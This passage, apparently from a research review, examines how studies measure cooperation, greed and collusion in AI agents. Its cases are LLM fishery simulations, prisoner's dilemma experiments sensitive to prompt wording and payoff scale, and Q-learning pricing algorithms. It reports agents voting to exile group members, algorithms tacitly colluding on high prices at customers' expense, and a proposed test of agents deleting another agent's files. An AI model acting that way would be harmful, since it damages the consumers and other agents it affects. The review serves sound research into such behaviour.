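An agent that over-fishes may be greedy or may misunderstand how the fish regrow, and its catch can be the same in either case. Suppose one agent wrongly believes that the lake refills completely every month, whatever the group leaves. It wants to be fair, so it takes a fifth of the 100 tons, which is 20. Another agent knows that its sustainable share is 10 tons but takes 20 to get ahead.

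If the other four agents take 10 tons each, 40 tons remain and the lake recovers to 80. The mistaken agent now takes a fifth of 80, or 16 tons. The greedy agent also takes 16 tons, twice the sustainable share of 8. Their catches will match every month because a fifth of the stock is always twice a tenth of it, so nobody could tell the two agents apart from their catches under these rules, however long the record.

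Changing the rules can distinguish a greedy agent from a mistaken one. If the fish tripled each month instead of doubling, the group could take two thirds of a full lake, or about 13 tons each. The greedy agent would take about 27 tons, while the mistaken one would still take 20. Researchers could also tell both agents the sustainable share, which should change only the mistaken agent's catch.

Piatti and colleagues did something close to the second test. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and runs lasted four months longer on average. In the replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence, but lasted all 12 months with it, at the best possible catch. A greedy agent that already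 knew the figure would have learned nothing from the sentence, so these results suggest that the agents had miscalculated. However, the sentence also gives agents a number to copy and reminds them that others are fishing. Giving them a wrong figure, such as 15 tons, would show whether they work out the limit or just repeat the number.

GovSim also tested the models' reasoning separately. Accuracy at working out the sustainable catch, when told that everyone would take the same amount, explained 76% of the variation between models in survival time. Accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch when acting alone explained 92%, but that test is so similar to the game that greed could lower both results. Even in that test, no model chose sustainably more than 30% of the time. In the commons game, a lone agent had learned to harvest sustainably, so the group's failure there is better evidence of a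 social dilemma than the language models' failure.

Bad arithmetic doesn't explain everything, though. Curvo and colleagues also wrote a version in which housemates must remove trash before it makes their home unlivable. The mathematics was the same, but most models that had failed the lake version succeeded in this one, including GPT-4o-mini. A fixed inability to do the arithmetic, or a fixed level of greed, would have made them fail both. The researchers suggest that the models treated the prospect of a loss differently, and note that the agents talked about taking turns, as people do with chores.

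The agents' own explanations do little to show why they over-harvest. In one mixed group, a GPT-4o-mini agent called Luke took 20 tons in the first month. When a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed a limit of 10, Luke replied that the larger catch had seemed a way to "get ahead" and that the lake would not recover if everyone did the same. Luke thus gave both greed and a mistake as reasons, and only after someone had complained.

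Agents might also take the same catch out of fear. They can't talk before the first harvest, and an agent that expects the others to empty the lake gains nothing by holding back. But agents can still avoid over-fishing without talking first. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents instructed to consider first whether they were competing for the same resource all took 10 tons in month one.

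Piatti and colleagues introduced greed deliberately by adding a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents and instructing it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and equality from 94.4 to 71.7 out of 100. In the replication, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake with perfect equality, so no single greedy agent was responsible. The collapse could still have come from a shared mistake, shared fear or equal greed among all five agents.

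Warnings could help show whether an agent is over-fishing by mistake. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), adapted from GovSim, alerts agents when the stock falls below 40% of capacity and again below 20%. If an agent keeps over-fishing after both alerts, a mistake is a less plausible explanation.

### When restraint means going without

Newer models can often sustain a fishery when fish are plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each agent needs seven units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. In the standard version, 72.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds, and in 52.5% nobody starved. These figures are not directly comparable with GovSim's original ones, because the need for food changes the game.

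When agents could also write laws and vote on them, the figures were 85% and 75%, although the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The over-harvesting score barely changed, from 20.8 to 19.8, so it would not have shown any benefit.

In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 28 units, while the five agents need seven each, or 35 in total. Without laws, only 20% of runs lasted, and someone starved in every run. Over-harvesting scores more than doubled, to 54.4. Agents that take only what they need will over-fish this lake without being greedy or making a mistake.

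As in the commons game, one way to avoid starvation is to have fewer agents, and the laws could exile a member. When Rehm let the models reason at length, 11 of 40 runs lasted without anyone starving, and all 11 had reduced the group's membership. A count of exiles would make these groups look the most hostile. The count would also depend on how the ballot presented the law. In a controlled test, agents passed the same exile law 8% of the time when a preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later.

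*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point at which over-use begins. Four copies of a model each ran a household that drew on a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds, and each was told to keep its own household's supply going. The households couldn't communicate, but they could see the reserve and its expected inflow. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the households needed, and overdrew it when it could not.

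Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what purely self-interested households would do. Households that valued each round 5% less than the one before preserved the reserve even under scarcity, but those that discounted each round by 10% ran it down, much as the models had. The researchers therefore describe the models' behaviour as impatient.

A simpler possibility is that the households may have asked for what they needed each night without considering the reserve. In the scarcest condition, their normal needs were 1.2 times the fastest rate at which the reserve could refill. The models' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times that rate, though the three models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48. Households that ignored the reserve would also do no damage in times of plenty. Showing each household a forecast of the reserve at the current rate of use would help separate the explanations,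 because households that had overlooked the problem should cut back, while impatient ones would have little reason to.

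## Language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: counting defections

In the fisheries, a model could take too much because it had miscalculated how fast the fish stock regrows. Such mistakes are less likely in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two moves and four payoffs. Researchers also decide in advance which move counts as defection. These features have made the game a standard test of whether language models cooperate.

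In a typical experiment, a program sends the model a prompt that explains the rules, lists the payoffs and asks for a move. The prompt often includes a persona, a short description of the character or aims the model should adopt. The program extracts a move from the model's reply, gets the other player's move, and adds both to the history shown in the next round. Afterwards, the researchers calculate the cooperation rate, the share of the model's moves that were labelled cooperative.

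### One rate, many rules

A player's defection rate does not show which rule the player follows. Against a partner that always defects, for example, tit-for-tat defects in every round after the first, so its rate is almost the same as that of unconditional defection.

Mistakes can also have very different effects under different rules. Two tit-for-tat players normally cooperate on all 20 moves of a ten-round game. Suppose one of them defects by accident in round two. The other copies the defection in round three, while the first goes back to cooperating. In round four they swap roles, and so on until the end. One slip has produced nine defections in 20 moves. The table shows what the same slip does when both players follow other well-known rules:

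| Rule that both players follow | Defections in 20 moves | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 95% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: repeat your last move if the other player cooperated, otherwise switch | 3 | 85% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 55% |
| Grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect | 16 | 20% |

All four pairs would have a rate of 100% without the slip. The slip makes the rates seem to rank the pairs from friendly to hostile, though each pair had only one unprovoked defection.

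Researchers can learn more by varying the opponent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 13 opponents with fixed rules, so every model faced the same behaviour. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 strategies and described their play by niceness (not defecting first), provocability (retaliating after a defection) and generosity (forgiving a defection). *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three older models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, mostly defected under conditions that discouraged cooperation, but began by trusting the other player, somewhat like grim trigger. Most people in the same position defect from the start, a difference that a low overall cooperation rate would not show.

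Similar averages can even hide opposite responses. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared small open models with data from an earlier experiment on people. People cooperated on 56.1% of moves with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Microsoft's Phi model cooperated on 28.0% with a fixed partner and 50.0% with changing partners. Averaged over both conditions, the rates are similar, at 42% for people and 39% for Phi, even though changing partners had opposite effects on them. Gao and Raffo apparently ran only one 100-round game per model in each condition, so the results are weak evidence about Phi in general.

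### Multiplying every payoff

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested a change that should have no effect, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number. Their prompt describes a criminal interrogation, and the payoffs are penalties that each agent should keep as low as possible. The agent's own penalty comes first:

| | Other picks A | Other picks B |
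|---|---|---|
| **Option A (defect)** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Option B (cooperate)** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Picking A instead of B saves an agent 4 points if the other agent picks A and 2 points if the other picks B. If every penalty is 1,000 times larger, A saves 4,000 or 2,000 points. This only changes the units, like quoting prices in pence instead of pounds, so A is still the better choice in each single round, and every comparison between outcomes, or between gambles on them, stays the same.

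This reasoning assumes the agent cares only about the penalties. An agent might also value loyalty to a loyal partner at a fixed 3 points. It would not betray that partner to save 2 points at the original scale, but it would do so to save 20 points when the penalties are ten times larger. An agent with a fixed concern for its partner should therefore cooperate less as the penalties grow.

Han and colleagues paired each of five commercial models with a copy of itself for ten rounds. They used ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original penalties, and prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish, which gave four pairings. They ran ten games for each combination, or 10,000 in total. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the scales. It also gives the persona effect,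 which is the cooperation rate for agents told they were cooperative minus the rate for agents told they were selfish.

| Model | Lowest and highest rate | Persona effect at the two smallest scales | Persona effect at the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37%, 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44%, 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68%, 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
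| Qwen3 235B | 40%, 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, 91% | −44 points | −30 points |

Some gap between the highest and lowest of ten averages is expected by chance even if scale has no effect, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. For every model, at most about one shuffle in 400 produced a gap as large as the real one.

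Grok's cooperation rate changed most, rising from 27% of moves at the smallest scale to 91% when the penalties were twice their original size. In English, it rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest. A fixed concern for the partner would produce the opposite pattern. GPT also cooperated more at larger scales, while Qwen cooperated slightly less, so no single attitude to stakes fits all the models.

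Cooperation changed mostly at or below the original scale, and raising the scale further had no consistent effect. One possible reason is that models process small decimals differently from whole numbers. In a check on Gemini, writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by only about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10 points. This makes a simple formatting effect less likely, but the check covered only one model and one kind of format.

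Retaliation did not cause the effect either, because Grok's cooperation already varied by 76 points across the scales in the first round, when agents had seen only the prompt.

The choice of scale can also change which model looks more cooperative. Claude cooperated more than Grok at the smallest scale (41% to 27%) but less at the original scale (45% to 81%). A researcher who tested only one of these scales would not have seen the ranking reverse.

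Averaging across models hides much of this variation because the models often moved in opposite directions. Individual models varied by an average of 25 points across the scales, while the five-model average varied by 15.

A low cooperation rate in these games would not be good evidence of hostility, because the prompt specified ten rounds. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that defection can be the payoff-maximising choice when players know how many rounds there are. In the last round, a player has no future cooperation to protect and does better by defecting. If both players expect this, they have no future cooperation to protect in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

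### "You are selfish"

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Qwen and Grok still did this, while Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, as expected. The assigned persona had almost no effect on GPT at these scales. Averaged over all scales, Qwen cooperated on 80% of moves when told it was selfish and 7% when told it was cooperative.

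The crime story may explain part of this. A suspect who "cooperates" could be one who helps the interrogator, and Han and colleagues think Qwen and Grok most likely interpreted the persona that way. If so, those models followed the instruction, but the researchers counted their cooperation with the interrogator as defection. The story can't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed at small scales, since it was the same throughout. Using a neutral story with the same numbers would test how much the interrogation setting matters.

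The reversal did not appear in a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cooperated much more with the cooperative persona at every scale. Han and colleagues reported this model separately because its maker offered it only as a preview.

The goal is also worded differently in the Arabic and Chinese prompts, which describe the numbers as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. If an agent treats the numbers as rewards, option B is better for it whatever the other player does, since it gets 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0. Han and colleagues count option B as cooperation, so a purely selfish agent that read the prompt this way would have a cooperation rate of 100%.

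The results don't suggest that most models did so. At the original scale, Claude cooperated more in Chinese (69%) than in English (44%), but GPT cooperated less (49% versus 86%). Han and colleagues kept these prompts to match an earlier protocol exactly. The wording is the same at every scale, so comparisons between scales within a language are fair, but differences between languages may come from the goal sentence.

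A related confusion appears in a forerunner of the study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025). It uses the same matrix and calls the numbers payoffs, but it labels option A as defection, which is correct only if the numbers are penalties. Swapping the labels would turn a cooperation rate of 80% into 20%, so researchers need to check them against the exact text the model received.

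### Guessing a rule from ten moves

Han and colleagues also tried to identify the rule each agent was following by comparing its moves with four candidates: always cooperate; always defect; tit-for-tat; and win-stay, lose-shift. Often several rules fit equally well. If both players cooperate throughout, the moves fit every rule except always defect, and no analysis of those moves can distinguish between the other three.

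When no rule exactly fitted a player's moves, a small neural network chose the most similar one. Han and colleagues trained it on artificial games in which players followed the four rules with occasional errors. It identified the correct rule in 98.5% of the games held back for testing, but in only 81% when players made errors on a fifth of their moves. Claude's and GPT's moves differed from the nearest rule in about two rounds out of ten, so the rules assigned to them are especially uncertain.

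Of the agents labelled tit-for-tat, 95% did not fit any of the four rules exactly. For win-stay, lose-shift, the figure was 97%. The network has no "none of these" option, so it gives one of the four labels even to an agent that follows some other rule. Han and colleagues therefore describe the labels as resemblances. If more agents receive the tit-for-tat label at one scale than at another, their moves have changed, but they have not necessarily begun to copy their partners.

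Models with similar overall rates can still differ in their patterns of moves. Claude's overall rate was 42% and Qwen's was 44%, but Claude's agents always or never cooperated in only 9% of cases, compared with 60% for Qwen's.

Researchers can also measure what the agents' moves depend on. Reciprocity is how much more often an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated than after its partner has defected. Persistence is how much more often an agent cooperates after it has cooperated itself than after it has defected. Pure tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. Claude scored 0.24 on reciprocity and 0.29 on persistence, and Qwen scored −0.10 and 0.75. All five models had higher persistence than reciprocity, so Han and colleagues concluded that the agents' moves depended more on their own past moves than on their partners'.

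However, these figures combine agents that had opposite personas. Suppose each Qwen agent ignored earlier moves and cooperated 80% of the time if told it was selfish and 7% if told it was cooperative. An agent that had just cooperated would then probably be a "selfish" one, and so likely to cooperate again. This alone would produce a persistence of about 0.54. Calculating persistence separately for each persona would show how much of the 0.75 comes from agents repeating their own moves.

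### The same persona in a different layout

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told agents to be strategic and maximise their own payoff. They varied only the format of this persona, writing it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They ran each version in 30 ten-round games between two copies of the same model.

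GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek could reasonably have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

The researchers also varied the wording of the game and the layout of the history. One version of the rules used the usual names for the moves, another called them "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and a third described them in terms of risk. The moral wording tended to increase cooperation. The history appeared as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the largest difference between any two versions, in percentage points:

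| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Wording of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 (not significant) | 9 |
| Layout of the history | 6 | 3 (not significant) | 14 (not significant) | 1 (not significant) |

DeepSeek's 8-point gap is the largest among the three layouts, which may be why it exceeds the 1 point in the earlier paper.

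In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 cooperated on 98.2% of moves with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The agents' persona told them to maximise their own payoff, and each earns 3 points per round if both cooperate but only 1 if both defect. Self-interest could therefore have led them to keep cooperating, so the high rate doesn't show that they were generous. The lower rate doesn't show that they had become more selfish either, because they earned about 1.5 points less per round with the list and so were worse at maximising their own payoff.

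Changing the prompt can have a larger effect when a model plays against a copy of itself. Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed opponents: tit-for-tat, one that chose at random, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. Changing the prompt from the paragraph to the list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against these opponents, compared with 75 against a copy. A likely reason is that a copy can answer one defection with another, while three of the four fixed opponents don't respond to the model's moves. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek's cooperation moved less against a copy than against the fixed opponents.

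Ye and colleagues describe the three personas as having the same meaning. It is hard to turn a paragraph into a list or table without changing a few words, so the wording may account for some of the gap. But most researchers would not think any such changes worth reporting, which is enough to make the rate unreliable as a description of the model.

Some recorded defections may not be choices. Ye and colleagues recorded a defection if the program still couldn't read a model's reply after one retry, and Han and colleagues did so after three failed attempts. A persona that led a model to answer in the wrong format would therefore make it look less cooperative. Han and colleagues set a limit of 2% for such replies in each run, and found none in the records they kept for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Reporting the number of unreadable replies beside each rate would show how common they are for other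 models.

### Kindness, confusion and following the prompt

Economists faced a similar problem with people. In a public-goods game, each player receives some money and can keep it or put it into a shared pool. The experimenter increases the pool and divides it equally among the players. Players get back less than one unit for each unit they contribute, but the group as a whole gains. A selfish player who understands the rules should contribute nothing, but people usually contribute something.

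In 2002 Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban had some participants play with computers and told them that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance. No other person could benefit, so generosity was not a good explanation for giving. They compared these games with ordinary ones and attributed about half of people's contributions to confusion.

Many people in these games are "conditional cooperators", who give more when others do, and economists had often taken this as a sign of fair-mindedness. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West found that people fell into the same types when they played with computers, and that those who misunderstood how to make the most money tended to give more.

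One reply is that confusion accounts for only part of the giving. James Andreoni concluded in 1995 that about half of the people who cooperated understood that they could gain by giving nothing, and gave out of some form of kindness. Another reply is that people may treat a computer like a person out of habit, so a contribution in a game against a computer could be misplaced kindness. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that every contribution measures concern for others.

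*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparable test for language models. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. An equal share is 20 units, half of each player's starting amount.

When the chance of catastrophe is zero, a contribution helps nobody, because players never get the pool back and there is no catastrophe to prevent. Yet four of the five models contributed. If the models understood the game, concern for the group can't explain this.

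The models may have misunderstood the risk, but there is some evidence against that. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which of two strategies earned more on average at different levels of risk, yet their contributions in the game hardly changed with the risk.

The models may instead have treated reaching the target as their task. The standard prompt included the instruction that the group "must" reach it and gave the players no goal of their own. More neutral wording did not reduce contributions at zero risk, but telling agents that only their own final payoff mattered reduced them for most models. The prompt also contained two hints at an equal split. Huynh and colleagues tested removing these hints only when there was some risk, so the hints could still account for part of the giving at zero risk.

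Models can also cooperate for selfish reasons. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and eight defected almost every time. The researchers then gave the models a score for how similar the other player was to them. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%.

A seventh model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated most at 80% similarity and never above that. It defected almost every time when given no similarity score, but cooperated on about 42% of moves in Han and colleagues' ten-round games. These two results don't conflict, because repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, but neither is the model's general cooperation rate.

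Kundu and colleagues also had another language model check the written reasoning of five of the nine models for 17 kinds of justification. The models' own payoff was an important consideration throughout, while the welfare of both players seldom came up. In many cases, the reasoning was that a similar player would probably make the same choice, so cooperating would probably lead to mutual cooperation, which pays more than mutual defection. This reasoning fits the way the models' choices changed with the score, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does.

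### What a cooperation rate can support

One defence of cooperation rates is that behaviour is still real when it depends on context. If a company describes its agent's aims in a bulleted list and the agent then defects, the agent's partners lose just as much as if it had a fixed hostile character. Human cooperation also depends on context, and we still consider it real. People in the data that Gao and Raffo used cooperated about twice as often with a fixed partner as with changing ones.

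The defence is right about the behaviour, but it doesn't justify treating the rate as a trait of the model. A person who keeps the same partner has a reason to cooperate, since the partner can return the favour later, whereas a new layout gives an agent no such reason. Ye and colleagues similarly ask whether a change is relevant to the claim. If cooperation varies with something relevant, such as the moral wording of the rules, the researcher should limit the claim to those conditions, but if it varies with something irrelevant, such as bullet points, the result depends on how the researcher built the test.

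Han and colleagues' data contain some evidence of stable differences between models. They calculated an average rate for each combination of model, language and scale. The choice of model explained 45% of the variation among these averages, and scale alone explained 6%. Gemini cooperated on 75% of moves overall and Claude on 42%. But another 35% of the variation came from models responding differently to scale and language. The averages also combine all the personas, whose effects were often larger than the gap between Gemini and Claude, and every game used the same crime story.

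A cooperation rate can support a narrow claim, such as that two copies of GPT-5.2 with a particular persona and payoffs cooperated on 98% of moves in ten-round games. Comparing rates can also show the effect of changing one condition while keeping the others fixed. Researchers can say that one model is generally more cooperative than another only if the difference persists across several layouts, scales, stories and opponents. Testing this need not be expensive, since Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their whole study, including pilot and failed runs.

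Such results may not carry over to practical work. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), studies of strategic games have typically used plain models with a scripted prompt and no tools. An agent that edits files or negotiates for a customer has many more possible actions, none of them labelled "defect".

The study of 41 models mentioned at the start provides some evidence of a link, because behaviour in six economic games predicted how well teams of the models did on scientific work. But it used several games instead of a single defection count, and it tested teamwork rather than restraint towards an agent with a different task. A closer test would count models' defections across many versions of the prisoner's dilemma and then give the same models conflicting jobs on a shared computer. If the count measures a general willingness to gain at others' expense, the models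 that defect more should also be more likely to delete another agent's files after learning that the files are in use.

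## Pricing algorithms: high prices as a sign of collusion

In the prisoner's dilemma, researchers usually treat cooperation as the good outcome, but cooperation between sellers' pricing programs comes at their customers' expense. Economists call it collusion, and it can be tacit, meaning the sellers never discuss it. Tacit collusion between programs is hard to observe, so researchers often start by looking for high prices, which are easy to see.

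### Competitive and monopoly prices

The usual benchmark is the Bertrand–Nash price, at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Any price above it is supra-competitive. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge to maximise total profit.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The table shows what a seller earns per potential customer, using figures from den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of the study:

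| | Other charges the monopoly price | Other charges the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge the monopoly price** | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| **Charge the competitive price** | 0.368 | 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the competitive price is defection. To measure how far sellers have escaped from it, Calvano and colleagues use an index called the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

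If each seller earns 0.300, the profit gain is (0.300 − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223), or about 67%. Profits are only about 35% above the competitive level, not 67%, and even a monopoly would raise them by just 51%.

### How the algorithms learned high prices

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, the method behind the agents in Gathering, but with a table in place of a neural network. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its table had an entry for each price it could charge after each possible pair of prices in the previous round, or 15 × 225 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates all future profit, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. After each round, the algorithm updates only the entry it has just used:

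new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

If the old estimate is 6.0, the profit is 0.3 and the best next estimate is 6.2, the new estimate is about 6.03. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often until their strategies stopped changing, which took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more.

In the main case, the profit gain averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Judging by den Boer and colleagues' figures, two sellers that always chose at random among the 15 prices would have a profit gain of about 50%, because most of those prices are above the competitive one. If the range of prices were centred on the competitive price, random choice would give about −44%. A positive profit gain therefore doesn't require a strategy. Random choice doesn't explain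 the 85%, though, because the algorithms had almost stopped choosing at random by the time Calvano and colleagues measured their profits.

Calvano and colleagues say that high prices alone don't prove collusion. By their definition, colluding sellers must have a way to reward high prices and punish low ones, so that undercutting is unprofitable. Den Boer and colleagues point out that two sellers that each charged the monopoly price whatever the other did would have a profit gain of 100% without colluding in this sense, because either could undercut the other and keep the extra profit.

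### Forcing a price cut

To test whether the algorithms punished price cuts, Calvano and colleagues waited until they had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. Apart from that cut, both algorithms followed their learned strategies. On average, the rival cut its price in response, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the algorithm that made it 3–4% of its future profit.

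After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

They also ran two controls in which punishment could not deter undercutting. In the first, the algorithms had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't respond to a cut. In the second, the algorithms maximised only the current round's profit, so the prospect of later punishment didn't affect their choices. Profit gains were small in both cases. The second control is more convincing because the algorithms still had the full table of 3,375 entries to learn, whereas removing memory shrinks the table to 15 entries and makes the competitive price much easier to find.

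### Learning in step

High prices can also come from the way algorithms learn. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied algorithms that have no memory of each other's moves and so cannot retaliate. The algorithms played a public-goods game in which two players each keep $2 or invest it in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor *g* and split equally. If *g* is 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other $3.80. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, yet the algorithms invested much of the time.

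Each algorithm updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. While both invest, investing looks good. Then one algorithm keeps its money as a random experiment, earns $3.80 and switches to keeping it. The other soon switches too, and both earn $2. Their estimates for keeping the money fall quickly because they keep it so often, but their estimates for investing still date from when both invested. Investing looks better again, so both return to it, and the cycle repeats.

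Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". In a simplified version where both algorithms start with the same estimates, it can last only if the share of random moves is below 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*). That limit is 67% when *g* is 1.8 and 18% when *g* is 1.2. The effect disappears if the algorithms update their estimates for every action at the same speed, as they could if they also received data on what the other action would have earned. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by John Asker and colleagues in which pricing algorithms given this kind of information learned competitive prices.

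Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, likewise argue that apparent collusion between algorithms operating batteries could come from too little exploration rather than from sophistication. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) applies this kind of explanation to Calvano and colleagues' results. It argues that simultaneous experiments and slow learning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and that the punishments do not keep the prices high. It reports that this can happen even with short-sighted algorithms and in settings without memory, which is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' controls. The amount of exploration may explain some of the difference. Banchio and Mantegazza's algorithms, for example, kept experimenting at a constant rate, while those of Calvano and colleagues gradually stopped.

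### Does the price war prove punishment?

Den Boer and colleagues reduced the market to the two prices in the table above so that they could list every strategy. They found three equilibria, in which neither seller could do better by changing only its own strategy: both always charge the competitive price, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay, lose-shift. The last two punish undercutting. In 1,000 simulations, 43% of pairs ended in one of those two, 4% ended in the competitive equilibrium, and 53% ended in no equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so high prices were much more common than collusive equilibria.

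They also constructed two strategies that pass the forced-cut test without being in equilibrium. The middle column shows their example, in which seller A must cut its price in round 1. The right-hand column shows what the same strategies do if B must cut instead:

| Round | A must cut (A's price, B's price) | B must cut (A's price, B's price) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | high, high | high, high |
| 1 | low, high | high, low |
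| 2 | low, low | high, high |
| 3 | high, high | high, high |

When A cuts its price, the result looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, and A usually loses. But A does nothing when B cuts, so B gains and has an incentive to cut again. Researchers therefore need to force each seller in turn to cut its price.

However, pairs like this can't explain most of Calvano and colleagues' result. Their two algorithms started out identical, so in about half of such pairs, the seller forced to cut its price would have been the one that could profit from doing so. If more than a tenth of pairs had been like this, more than 5% of the forced cuts would have been profitable.

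Researchers can also test for punishment by forcing one algorithm to raise its price. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price rises also set off price wars, and that algorithms could settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalise departures from those outcomes. The rival may therefore be reacting to anything unexpected, much as the Grim agent in Coins did, rather than protecting a high price. But a reaction that isn't specific to price cuts can still deter them.

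The strongest evidence of collusion in Calvano and colleagues' study comes from testing whether each algorithm's final strategy was the best reply to the other's along the path that prices took. This test doesn't require interpreting a price war. Both strategies were best replies in 51% of sessions, and the profit gain in those sessions averaged 85%. At such high prices, at least one seller could earn more in the current round by undercutting. If undercutting still wouldn't raise that seller's overall profit, the reason must be the rival's later response. In roughly half of the sessions, then, the rival's strategy kept prices high, however the algorithms came to learn it.

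That is close to the 43% in the two-price market. The two sides disagree more about whether reaching collusive equilibria half the time counts as "systematically" learning to collude than about how often algorithms reach them.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) proposes retraining one algorithm on its own as a further test, based on the idea that collusion depends on algorithms learning at the same time. It also warns against inspecting only an algorithm's inputs, because algorithms can learn to punish themselves after a price cut without using the rival's prices.

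### Would sellers use such algorithms?

Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that these algorithms would be useful to a real seller. The algorithms need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, but if each round's profit counts 5% less than the last, everything after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to the total. The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the sellers must adopt the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, and argues that this suggests they would need an explicit cartel agreement.

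Sellers could train their algorithms in advance, but Calvano and colleagues found that this helped only partly. When they paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though to a somewhat lower level than before.

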